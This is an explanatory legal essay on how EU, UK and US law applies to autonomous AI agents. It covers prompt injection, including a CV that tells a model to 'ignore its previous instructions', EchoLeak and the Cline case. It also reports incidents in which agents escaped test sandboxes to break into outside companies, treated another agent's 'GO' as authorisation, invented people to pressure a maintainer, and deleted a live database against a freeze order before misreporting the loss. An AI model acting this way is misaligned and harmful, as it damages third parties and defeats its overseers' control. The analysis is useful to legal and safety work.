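# How existing law applies to autonomous AI agents acting on organisations' systems and data

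## What an AI agent in an organisation is, and which laws reach it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Organisations use agents to answer customers, screen job applications, write and test code, process invoices and maintain servers. To do this, an agent needs accounts, passwords and permissions on the organisation's systems, and often on other people's. Lawmakers wrote almost all the rules that apply to agents with people, companies and ordinary programs in mind.

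Most agents share one design, built around a large language model, which is a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers connect the model to tools (a mail account, a database, a payment interface), sources of data and a memory. Someone sets a goal, and the model breaks it into steps and selects a tool for the first one. Ordinary software runs the tool and feeds the result back, and the model selects the next step. The loop runs until the agent reaches the goal, stops without reaching it or hands the case to a person. Some agents can also start other agents for sub-tasks, as the Australian cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK note in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

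*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies five features of an agent. It splits a goal into sub-tasks. It calls outside tools. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, though the degree varies, and some agents ask for confirmation before every action. It changes things outside itself, by sending an email, altering a record or moving money. It adjusts its plan to the results, retrying or changing course when a step fails. For a lawyer, the changes to outside systems matter most. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes them as a move "from content into conduct". Disputes over chatbots have mostly concerned their inputs and outputs, whereas an agent can access a computer or commit a company to a contract.

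When a customer wants a refund, a chatbot without tools can explain the refund policy and draft a letter, but a clerk then has to act. A fixed program can pay the refund without a clerk, but only under rules a programmer wrote, such as paying if the order number matches and the item came back within 30 days. An agent can read a rambling complaint, look up the order, discover that the courier left the parcel with a neighbour and settle on a partial refund that no programmer had provided for. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, draws a similar boundary around agents. It excludes chatbots that have no external tools, although it has seen them called "AI agents", and it contrasts the usually fixed method of traditional software with an agent's ability to generate different approaches to a goal. Because of that flexibility, finding out why an agent did something may take an intensive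 search through its logs.

EU law does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a help desk page on the EU's main AI statute, says that agents are not a separate category but that the statute's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. In the US, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar term, "electronic agent", which it defines roughly as an automated means of acting without human review at the time. Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough for today's products. Usage elsewhere is loose, but the choice of label makes little difference. In the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents working over long periods, while the cyber agencies also use the phrase for a single agent.

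### Prompt injection and least privilege

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system, because the system will read the CV.

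The weakness resembles an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with queries that specify in advance which part is command and which part is data. David C argues that this fix cannot be applied to language models. The developer's instructions and the stranger's document reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts the next piece of text from all of it. Training and filters lower the odds of a successful attack, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness, and advises designers to limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds.

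That advice rests on the principle of least privilege. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its *least privilege* glossary entry that a system should restrict users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their assigned tasks need. An assistant that only sorts email needs permission to read it, but not to send or delete it. The cyber agencies give an invented example of a procurement agent with too much access. A company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only on the first day. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to gain the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from the agent's own account.

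David C also endorses a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Applied literally, the rule would limit an agent that reads mail from strangers to what a stranger may do, which would exclude much of what companies buy agents for.

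### The companies and people around an agent

Several companies are usually involved in building and using one agent. The model provider develops the underlying general-purpose model. The agent provider builds the agent on that model and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent on its own systems or data, and the user is the person who gives it tasks, often one of the deployer's employees. A third party is anyone outside these companies whose systems, data or money the agent affects. One company can have several of these roles, and some large developers sell both a model and an agent built on it. Nannini and colleagues point out that even then, EU law treats the model and the agent as separate objects, each with its own obligations.

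Because of this split, a model provider may not know whose mailbox its model will read, and the deployer may never have seen the provider's tests. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents amplify such information gaps. The ICO says that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they develop, deploy or integrate, but it also lists the allocation of responsibilities along the supply chain among the new risks.

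The word "agent" can mislead here because, in the law of agency, it means someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and can bind the principal by contract. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the duties and liabilities below fall on companies and people.

### What makes a law apply

A law can apply to a thing, a role or an event. Product and AI rules apply to things. They take effect when a company puts a certain kind of product on the market, usually before the product has affected anyone. A product's purpose can matter more than its technology. Nannini and colleagues compare an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. The two may run on identical software, but the EU AI Act subjects the first to its full safety requirements and the second only to transparency rules.

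Other laws apply to organisations because of their role. A bank, a power company or an organisation that decides how to use personal data has duties whatever software it runs, and those duties cover an agent once it becomes part of the operation. Such duties can also affect suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for example, applies to banks and insurers, and affects their technology suppliers through their contracts.

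Some laws apply only after a particular event, such as a computer break-in, a data exposure or a loss. Once that event has happened, the product category and the sector may hardly matter.

Because the three routes are independent, one agent can fall under several laws at once. Nannini and colleagues sensibly advise providers to begin with an inventory of everything the agent does, touches and connects to. They also conclude that the trigger is always an agent's external effects and never its internal architecture, but "always" is too strong because how the agent is supplied can also matter. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software products placed on the market. By the same researchers' account, an agent sold as an installable program falls under the Act, while the same agent offered purely as a web service may not, even though its effects on the outside world could be identical. The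 law firm Mishcon de Reya tells clients in *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) that most agents fall within the Act. That is hard to reconcile with Nannini and colleagues' observation that hosted services dominate the market. Their narrower reading fits the text better, because the Act covers remote processing as part of a product and not as a service on its own.

The main regimes in the EU, the UK and the US, with their triggers, are these:

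| | Regime | Attaches to | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Thing | A company supplies or uses an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU; the strictest system rules depend on intended purpose |
| EU | Cyber Resilience Act | Thing | A company places software or hardware with a network connection on the EU market |
| EU | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Role | An organisation processes personal data, for itself or for another |
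| EU | NIS2 Directive | Role | An organisation counts as an essential or important entity, for example in energy, transport or health care |
| EU | DORA | Role | A company is a financial entity, such as a bank or insurer, or supplies technology services to one |
| EU | Revised Product Liability Directive | Event | A defective product, which can be software, causes damage to a person |
| EU | National hacking offences under Directive 2013/40/EU | Event | Someone intentionally enters an information system without the right to do so |
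| UK | Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | Thing | A company supplies a connectable ("smart") consumer product |
| UK | UK GDPR | Role | An organisation processes personal data, for itself or for another |
| UK | NIS Regulations 2018 | Role | A company runs an essential service or certain digital services |
| UK | Operational resilience rules | Role | A regulated financial firm provides important business services |
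| UK | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Event | Someone knowingly seeks unauthorised access to a program or data |
| US | Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | Role | A health plan, a care provider or a contractor of either handles patients' health information |
| US | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Role | A financial institution holds customers' personal financial information |
| US | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Event | Someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or beyond it |
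| US | Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Event | A business engages in an unfair or deceptive practice |
| US | California's AB 316 | Event | A plaintiff sues over harm allegedly caused by AI that the defendant developed, modified or used |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as reported in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Compliance guides from before the change often give August 2026 as the start date.

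### A health insurer's claims agent

In an invented example, a private health insurer in Germany deploys a claims agent. The insurer bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on a US company's model. The agent reads the mailbox to which customers send their claims and queries customers' health records. It approves payments of up to 500 euros on its own and passes larger ones to a claims handler. It also logs in to suppliers' portals. This use is plausible because the ICO mentions agents that could review unstructured claim records, flag possible fraud and make recommendations, although the insurer's agent also approves payments.

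The US company is the model provider, the vendor is the agent provider and the insurer is the deployer. The claims staff are the users. Customers and suppliers are third parties.

Anyone can email the claims mailbox, so anyone can attempt a prompt injection. Nannini and colleagues report the Spanish data protection authority's rule of thumb that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The claims agent combines all three for claims of 500 euros or less. The limit caps the size of each payment but not the number of payments, so forty false claims of 490 euros each would cost the insurer 19,600 euros without any reaching a claims handler.

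Several laws apply even when nothing has gone wrong. The AI Act covers the model and the agent separately. Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers the agent may depend on whether the insurer installs it or uses it over the web. The GDPR applies because the agent handles customers' records. DORA applies because the company is an insurer, and it also affects the vendor as the insurer's supplier.

If hidden text in an email leads the agent to send one customer's records to a stranger, the insurer has a personal data breach and perhaps also an incident under DORA, and the customer may seek compensation. If the agent also enters part of a supplier's portal that the supplier had closed to it, that may be unauthorised access under German criminal law. British or US hacking laws may also apply if the portal runs on a server in one of those countries.

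A small change in the facts can change which rules apply to the example. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of worked examples, places claims management in health insurance outside the high-risk category for insurance risk assessment and pricing, because such a system only checks whether a claim is valid or how much to pay. The same list treats AI that evaluates a person's eligibility for essential public benefits, including healthcare benefits, as high-risk. Most people in Germany belong to statutory sickness funds rather than private insurers, so the same agent could be classified as high-risk if a fund ran it. Lehtmets (2026), a regulatory adviser, writes in *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers* that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal separately with private and public-law insurers. Lehtmets adds that the guidelines are not binding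 and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give the authoritative interpretation. DORA would probably not apply to the sickness fund, because EU insurance regulation does not cover statutory social security.

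## What agents have done to real systems in 2025 and 2026

The insurer's claims agent could enter a closed part of a supplier's portal, wipe the insurer's own records, or leak a customer's file. Real cases of all three kinds became public in 2025 and 2026. In an intrusion, an agent enters a third party's system. In internal damage, it destroys or disables something belonging to its own deployer. In an injected leak, an outsider's text causes the agent to act against its deployer, usually to get data out. The kinds differ in who is harmed and in who, if anyone, gave the harmful instruction, and one event can combine them.

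### Intrusions into other organisations' systems

The best documented intrusion took place in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left off the filters that block hacking in its public products. It ran the agents in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Agents stuck on very hard tasks, some perhaps impossible, got out of that environment and looked for the answers elsewhere. No human directed them to do this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

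OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the escape to 8 July and the intrusion to 11–13 July. The agents used publicly visible login credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran commands on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, collected credentials for other internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other companies' services, one as a relay and another as storage, according to a notice that OpenAI first published on 21 July and later updated (OpenAI, 2026). None of this raised the agents' test scores. Most already had the answer but had wrongly concluded that the grader required more.

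Hugging Face detected the break-in itself within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous agent system whose underlying model the company could not identify. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to start a separate investigation, which found Hugging Face credentials. When the companies compared their findings on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

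OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to ExploitGym, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop.

Accounts differ on which Hugging Face database OpenAI's models accessed. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had taken test solutions from the production database, but *Hugging Face Breach*, a summary by the security vendor SOC Prime, reports that Hugging Face's later reconstruction ruled out its main production database and found access to an internal one holding five datasets that seemed related to the tests. The later account is probably more accurate, since Hugging Face could examine its own systems. The agents' recorded reasoning is hard to interpret. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized"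 and continued, while others declined to take part. These records may matter for criminal liability, which often depends on what someone knew.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three intrusions within two days. A fourth became known in August. In every case, Anthropic had told its model, Claude, to find a hidden piece of data on another machine, and had said the environment was a simulation without internet access. The environment did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic did not tell Claude which systems were off limits.

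| Model | What the agent did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Third parties that Anthropic has not named |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | The company, whose user data the agent downloaded in bulk and some of whose records it deleted |
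| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | The owners of 15 systems that ran the package, including a security company whose database the agent then entered |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that it was real | The company that ran the application |

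The earliest of the first three cases dated from April, so discovery took up to about three months. The Opus 4.6 case dated from January and took about seven months to discover. Two of the first three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the end of July.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. In September it reported that Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that it was not in one. Researchers reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers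 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. In legal terms, Anthropic's account moved from describing a mistake of fact to describing recklessness. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate all four cases.

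The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents an open internet connection to see what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. It too had switched off the model providers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In ten of them, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

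In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or instructed them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. In October, AISI (2026) examined how the model's failure to respect limits had contributed to the incident.

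Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Other agents acted on public websites in ways that fell short of a serious break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, and getting round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites, and Anthropic has told them. It says the impact was minimal, but outsiders cannot check this because it does not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request.

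On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department that received the tip. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of its instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

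The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for a two-month delay, although the gap was nearly twelve weeks. Anyone could use the form, so the problem was what the agent wrote rather than how it gained access.

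### Why most known intrusions come from tests

Almost every intrusion described above happened during a laboratory's test, and the organisations that ran the tests wrote most of the accounts. Test conditions make intrusions more likely than in ordinary use. Agents in the hacking exercises were instructed to attack something, with the usual filters off. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The insurer's claims agent has no instruction to hack anyone, so the rate of ten runs in 122 in AISI's exercise does not measure how often that agent would enter a supplier's system without permission.

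Ordinary companies may also miss intrusions that an AI laboratory would find. Anthropic keeps transcripts of its agents' work, yet its first search missed the January case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. Few deployers could do anything similar, and Anthropic's cases show that they cannot rely on victims to notice intrusions. The shortage of reports from banks, hospitals and insurers is therefore weak evidence that their agents have stayed within bounds.

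Self-disclosure also lets the company whose agent caused the trouble choose which details to include. Hugging Face, unusually, published its own account before it knew who was responsible, and the disagreement over its database shows how much a second account can change the understanding of an incident.

### Damage to the deployer's own systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to Lemkin's posts during the project, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Lemkin was working with the agent at the time and so discovered the deletion quickly.

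Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The freeze was only an instruction in a chat, and the agent still had permission to delete everything. It remains unclear why the agent deleted the data. It later wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own conduct is poor evidence, as Anthropic found with Claude.

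The Financial Times reported a comparable case in February 2026, in which engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a live system the previous December. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and a service that customers used to examine their costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon disputes that the agent was the cause and blamed user error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Both explanations can be true, since the agent chose a destructive step and a person had given it the power to carry that step out.

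OpenAI's agents also caused problems on OpenAI's own systems. On 4 July, before they reached Hugging Face, they used an internal software service so heavily that it went down. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents took administrator control of a research cluster and set up connections that may have exposed part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products. If those systems had held customers' records, the same conduct could also have raised questions about notification duties.

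### Leaks caused by an outsider's text

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and documents. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. An outsider with no access to a company's systems could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a harmless question about something related, it could retrieve the email along with internal material and send some of that material to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft, which Aim Security had told about the flaw months earlier, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected.

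Cline, which makes a coding agent, used another AI agent to sort bug reports that anyone could file. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a report could take over the sorting agent and lead to the theft of the credentials Cline used to publish its software. In February 2026, about a week after Khan made this public, an unknown attacker used stolen credentials to release an unauthorised version of Cline's product. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it, so the incident put unwanted software on customers' machines as well as compromising Cline's credentials.

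The outsider's text can also come from another AI agent. In AISI's test, an agent tried to plant instructions where other organisations' AI systems might read and follow them. In OpenAI's test, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

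## Whose act it is when an agent acts

In OpenAI's test, one agent took another agent's "GO" as authorisation. The message had no legal authority, because authority has to come from a person and an AI agent is not one. An agent cannot own money, and nobody can sue it. Its acts have legal consequences only if a court or regulator can treat them as the acts of a person or company. Contract, agency and tort law each have their own rules for attributing acts in this way, but some of the assumptions behind those rules do not hold for AI agents.

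Some scholars propose making AI agents legal persons. Shruti Rajagopalan argues against this in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, law has recognised nonhuman persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but human officeholders have always acted for them, and a court could question, prosecute or replace those humans. AI agents, by contrast, act themselves but have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible.

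Suppose the German health insurer's claims agent does two things that nobody at the insurer wanted. First, a customer emails a bill for 1,900 euros, and the agent replies that the insurer will pay it in full, although it may approve only up to 500 euros on its own. The next day, the agent logs in to a supplier's portal to fetch an invoice. The portal first shows a page of new terms, with higher prices and a longer notice period, and the agent clicks "accept" to get to the invoice.

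### The agent as the deployer's tool

The simplest approach treats the agent as a tool, so its acts are those of whoever uses it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that courts often follow, takes this position, describing computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Kolt (2026), *Governing AI Agents*). English judges reasoned similarly about a car park's ticket machine in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971). The owner made the offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and the motorist accepted it by paying.

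This approach assumes that a person decided beforehand, at least in outline, what the machine would do. The owner of the car park had set the price and the conditions, but nobody at the insurer had decided to pay 1,900 euros or to accept a longer notice period. Kolt points out that the Restatement limits its position with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support, although other scholars had already argued the opposite.

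The assumption matters most when the outcome depends on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange made trades at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled them, arguing that the trader who profited had known of the mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked for that knowledge in the programmer who wrote the trader's software, did not find it, and held the exchange liable for cancelling the trades. The method worked because the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. The engineers who trained the claims agent's model had never heard of the insurer's supplier, so examining what they knew would reveal nothing about the new terms.

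In the best-known AI case of this kind, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares in November 2022 after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

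In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian small-claims tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and had caused a loss when the customer relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract or had authority to make one. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit discusses the case under agency law and infers that companies will not be able to disclaim responsibility for AI tools they chose to deploy. That inference is reasonable, but it is broader than the decision. Air Canada said it would comply, and the decision stands, but a small-claims tribunal's rulings do not bind courts in Canada or elsewhere.

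### Contracts made by electronic agents

In the late 1990s, US lawmakers worried that contracts made by computers might be invalid because no human had agreed to them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, removed that doubt. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the programs' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual if the individual does something that he or she is free to refuse to do and has reason to know will cause the program to complete the transaction. Ordinary contract law determines the terms of these contracts.

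Gardhouse and colleagues describe a vending-machine agent, a Claude model that Anthropic let run a small shop in its office. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees pressed it. Under section 14, a buyer's contract would not fail merely because no human had approved the price.

Section 14 does not settle whether the program's act counts as the company's. Section 9 addresses this only by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which a party may prove in any manner. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar gap. Baker McKenzie notes that it protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", so judges must decide when attribution is appropriate.

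UETA's drafters assumed that a company consents to a certain kind of deal by setting up a program to make it. That is true of a web shop, whose owner has chosen the goods and prices, but less true of an agent that a company deployed for one task and that makes a contract while completing it. The company also cannot use Section 10 of the Act to undo its agent's mistake. That section lets an individual undo his or her own mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the program gave no chance to correct it.

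Two international texts also address automated contracting. Under article 12 of the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts, a contract is not invalid solely because no natural person reviewed each action of an automated system. The convention excludes consumer contracts. The UN trade law commission's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting goes further and attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An optional provision bars the other party from relying on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. Of all the provisions in these texts, this one comes closest to addressing a misbehaving agent, but a model law has no force until a state enacts it.

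### Actual and apparent authority

Under the Restatement, agency is a fiduciary relationship, meaning one of loyalty. It arises when a principal agrees that another party will represent it and follow its directions, and that party accepts the role. Both must be persons, a term that includes companies and government bodies. An AI agent is not a person and can neither consent nor owe loyalty. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that an AI agent cannot be an agent in this sense, and therefore uses agency law to analyse the problems of AI agents without claiming that it applies to them directly.

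In 2006, Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt considers such comparisons out of date because AI systems can now deceive people and withhold information. DeMott has since returned to the subject in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, which Gardhouse and colleagues list as forthcoming in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*.

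Courts could still borrow the rules on authority by analogy. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's commands, settings and permission switches could show express authority for an AI agent, and that repeatedly letting it do a type of task could show implied authority. The test is hard to apply to an AI agent because it depends on the agent's belief, and Kolt describes finding out what a model "knows" as an open scientific question. A court would probably have to ask what a reasonable human assistant would have understood from the same instructions.

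That substitute is weaker than it seems, because a human assistant reads instructions under a duty of loyalty. DeMott treats this duty as a benchmark for interpreting instructions, so an agent may not use a gap in them to benefit itself or a third party. Without the duty, the principal would have to foresee every gap and fill it in writing. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* adds that attackers can turn an AI agent against its own user, whereas agency law presumes a clean delegation from principal to agent. An employer could dismiss and sue a clerk who disloyally served a fraudster in this way, but neither threat influences software. Kolt also observes that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which rewards and penalties do little to cure even in people.

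Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic. They argue that modern software engineering addresses several of agency law's concerns, and arguably constrains a software agent more strongly than the law disciplines a human one. They rely particularly on client-server architecture, in which one program has to request an action from another computer, which can refuse. Their argument is convincing for payments. If the insurer's payment system rejects anything above 500 euros, no email can change that. But the payment system cannot stop the agent from writing to tell a customer that 1,900 euros are on the way.

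Apparent authority suits AI agents better, because it does not depend on the agent's state of mind. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. A private limit on the agent's power therefore does not defeat the claim of a third party who had no reason to know of it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects third parties to make this argument against businesses that use agents on their websites or in their dealings with customers. What people may reasonably believe about an AI agent is unsettled. However, an agent's own assurance that it has authority is not enough, and a customer who has manipulated an agent, or knows that it is malfunctioning, cannot reasonably rely on its promises.

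A company can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards. Under the doctrine of ratification, the law treats a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of the act as having authorised it. That knowledge could be hard to prove against a deployer that never reads its agent's logs.

When a human agent exceeds their authority and the principal is not bound, the outsider can usually claim damages from the agent for falsely implying that they had it. An AI agent cannot be sued and has no assets, so the outsider must hold the deployer responsible, show that another company was at fault, or bear the loss.

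Delegation adds to these difficulties. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. Some AI agents routinely start other agents. Kolt asks whether such subagents should report only to the agent that created them or also to the human principal.

The alleged agent in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case that lawyers often cite on AI and agency, is a company. Workday sells software that screens job applicants for employers. Derek Mobley, who had applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs through it, alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed part of the case to proceed. US discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents, and the court held it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional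 task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit wrote that the AI tools could function as the employer's agent, which obscures the fact that the alleged agent was Workday itself. Workday can consent to a role, owe duties and pay damages, so the court did not have to extend the concept of an agent to software.

On 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary certification to a collective action on age discrimination. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the court has also approved notice to potential members, who could number in the hundreds of millions. Neither ruling establishes that Workday discriminated or was an agent. The defendant is the supplier, although Baker Botts concludes that the case shows courts will hold deployers accountable. So far, *Mobley* supports the view that a supplier can face a claim directly when its customers have handed it a decision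 that the law regulates.

### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability makes employers responsible for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or deceit) that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It requires employment or a relationship close to it, a tort by the employee, and a sufficient connection between the tort and the job. German law is more lenient to employers. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, they can avoid liability by proving that they selected and supervised the employee with care.

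An AI agent has no employment contract, and it cannot commit a tort because only a person can owe a legal duty. A court could instead ask whether the act would have been a tort if an employee had done it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt cites, argue for judging AI agents by objective standards and ascribed intentions, so that nobody gets a lower duty of care by replacing a person with software. If courts did this, the easiest part to prove might be that the act was connected with the job. US law excludes from the scope of employment acts that an employee does only for his or her own purposes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to complete the task they had been given, even if their methods were unwelcome.

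A principal is less likely to be liable for an agent over which it has less control, which is why hiring a contractor usually brings less liability than employing someone. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warns that applying this rule to AI would reward companies for failing to control their agents. Kolt proposes allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. This is not current law, but it would extend liability to model and agent providers as well as deployers.

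Under another Restatement rule, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent, even if the agent commits no tort. This rule transfers more easily to AI because a human decision is at fault. However, it covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. California's AB 316 removes a different obstacle by barring defendants from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

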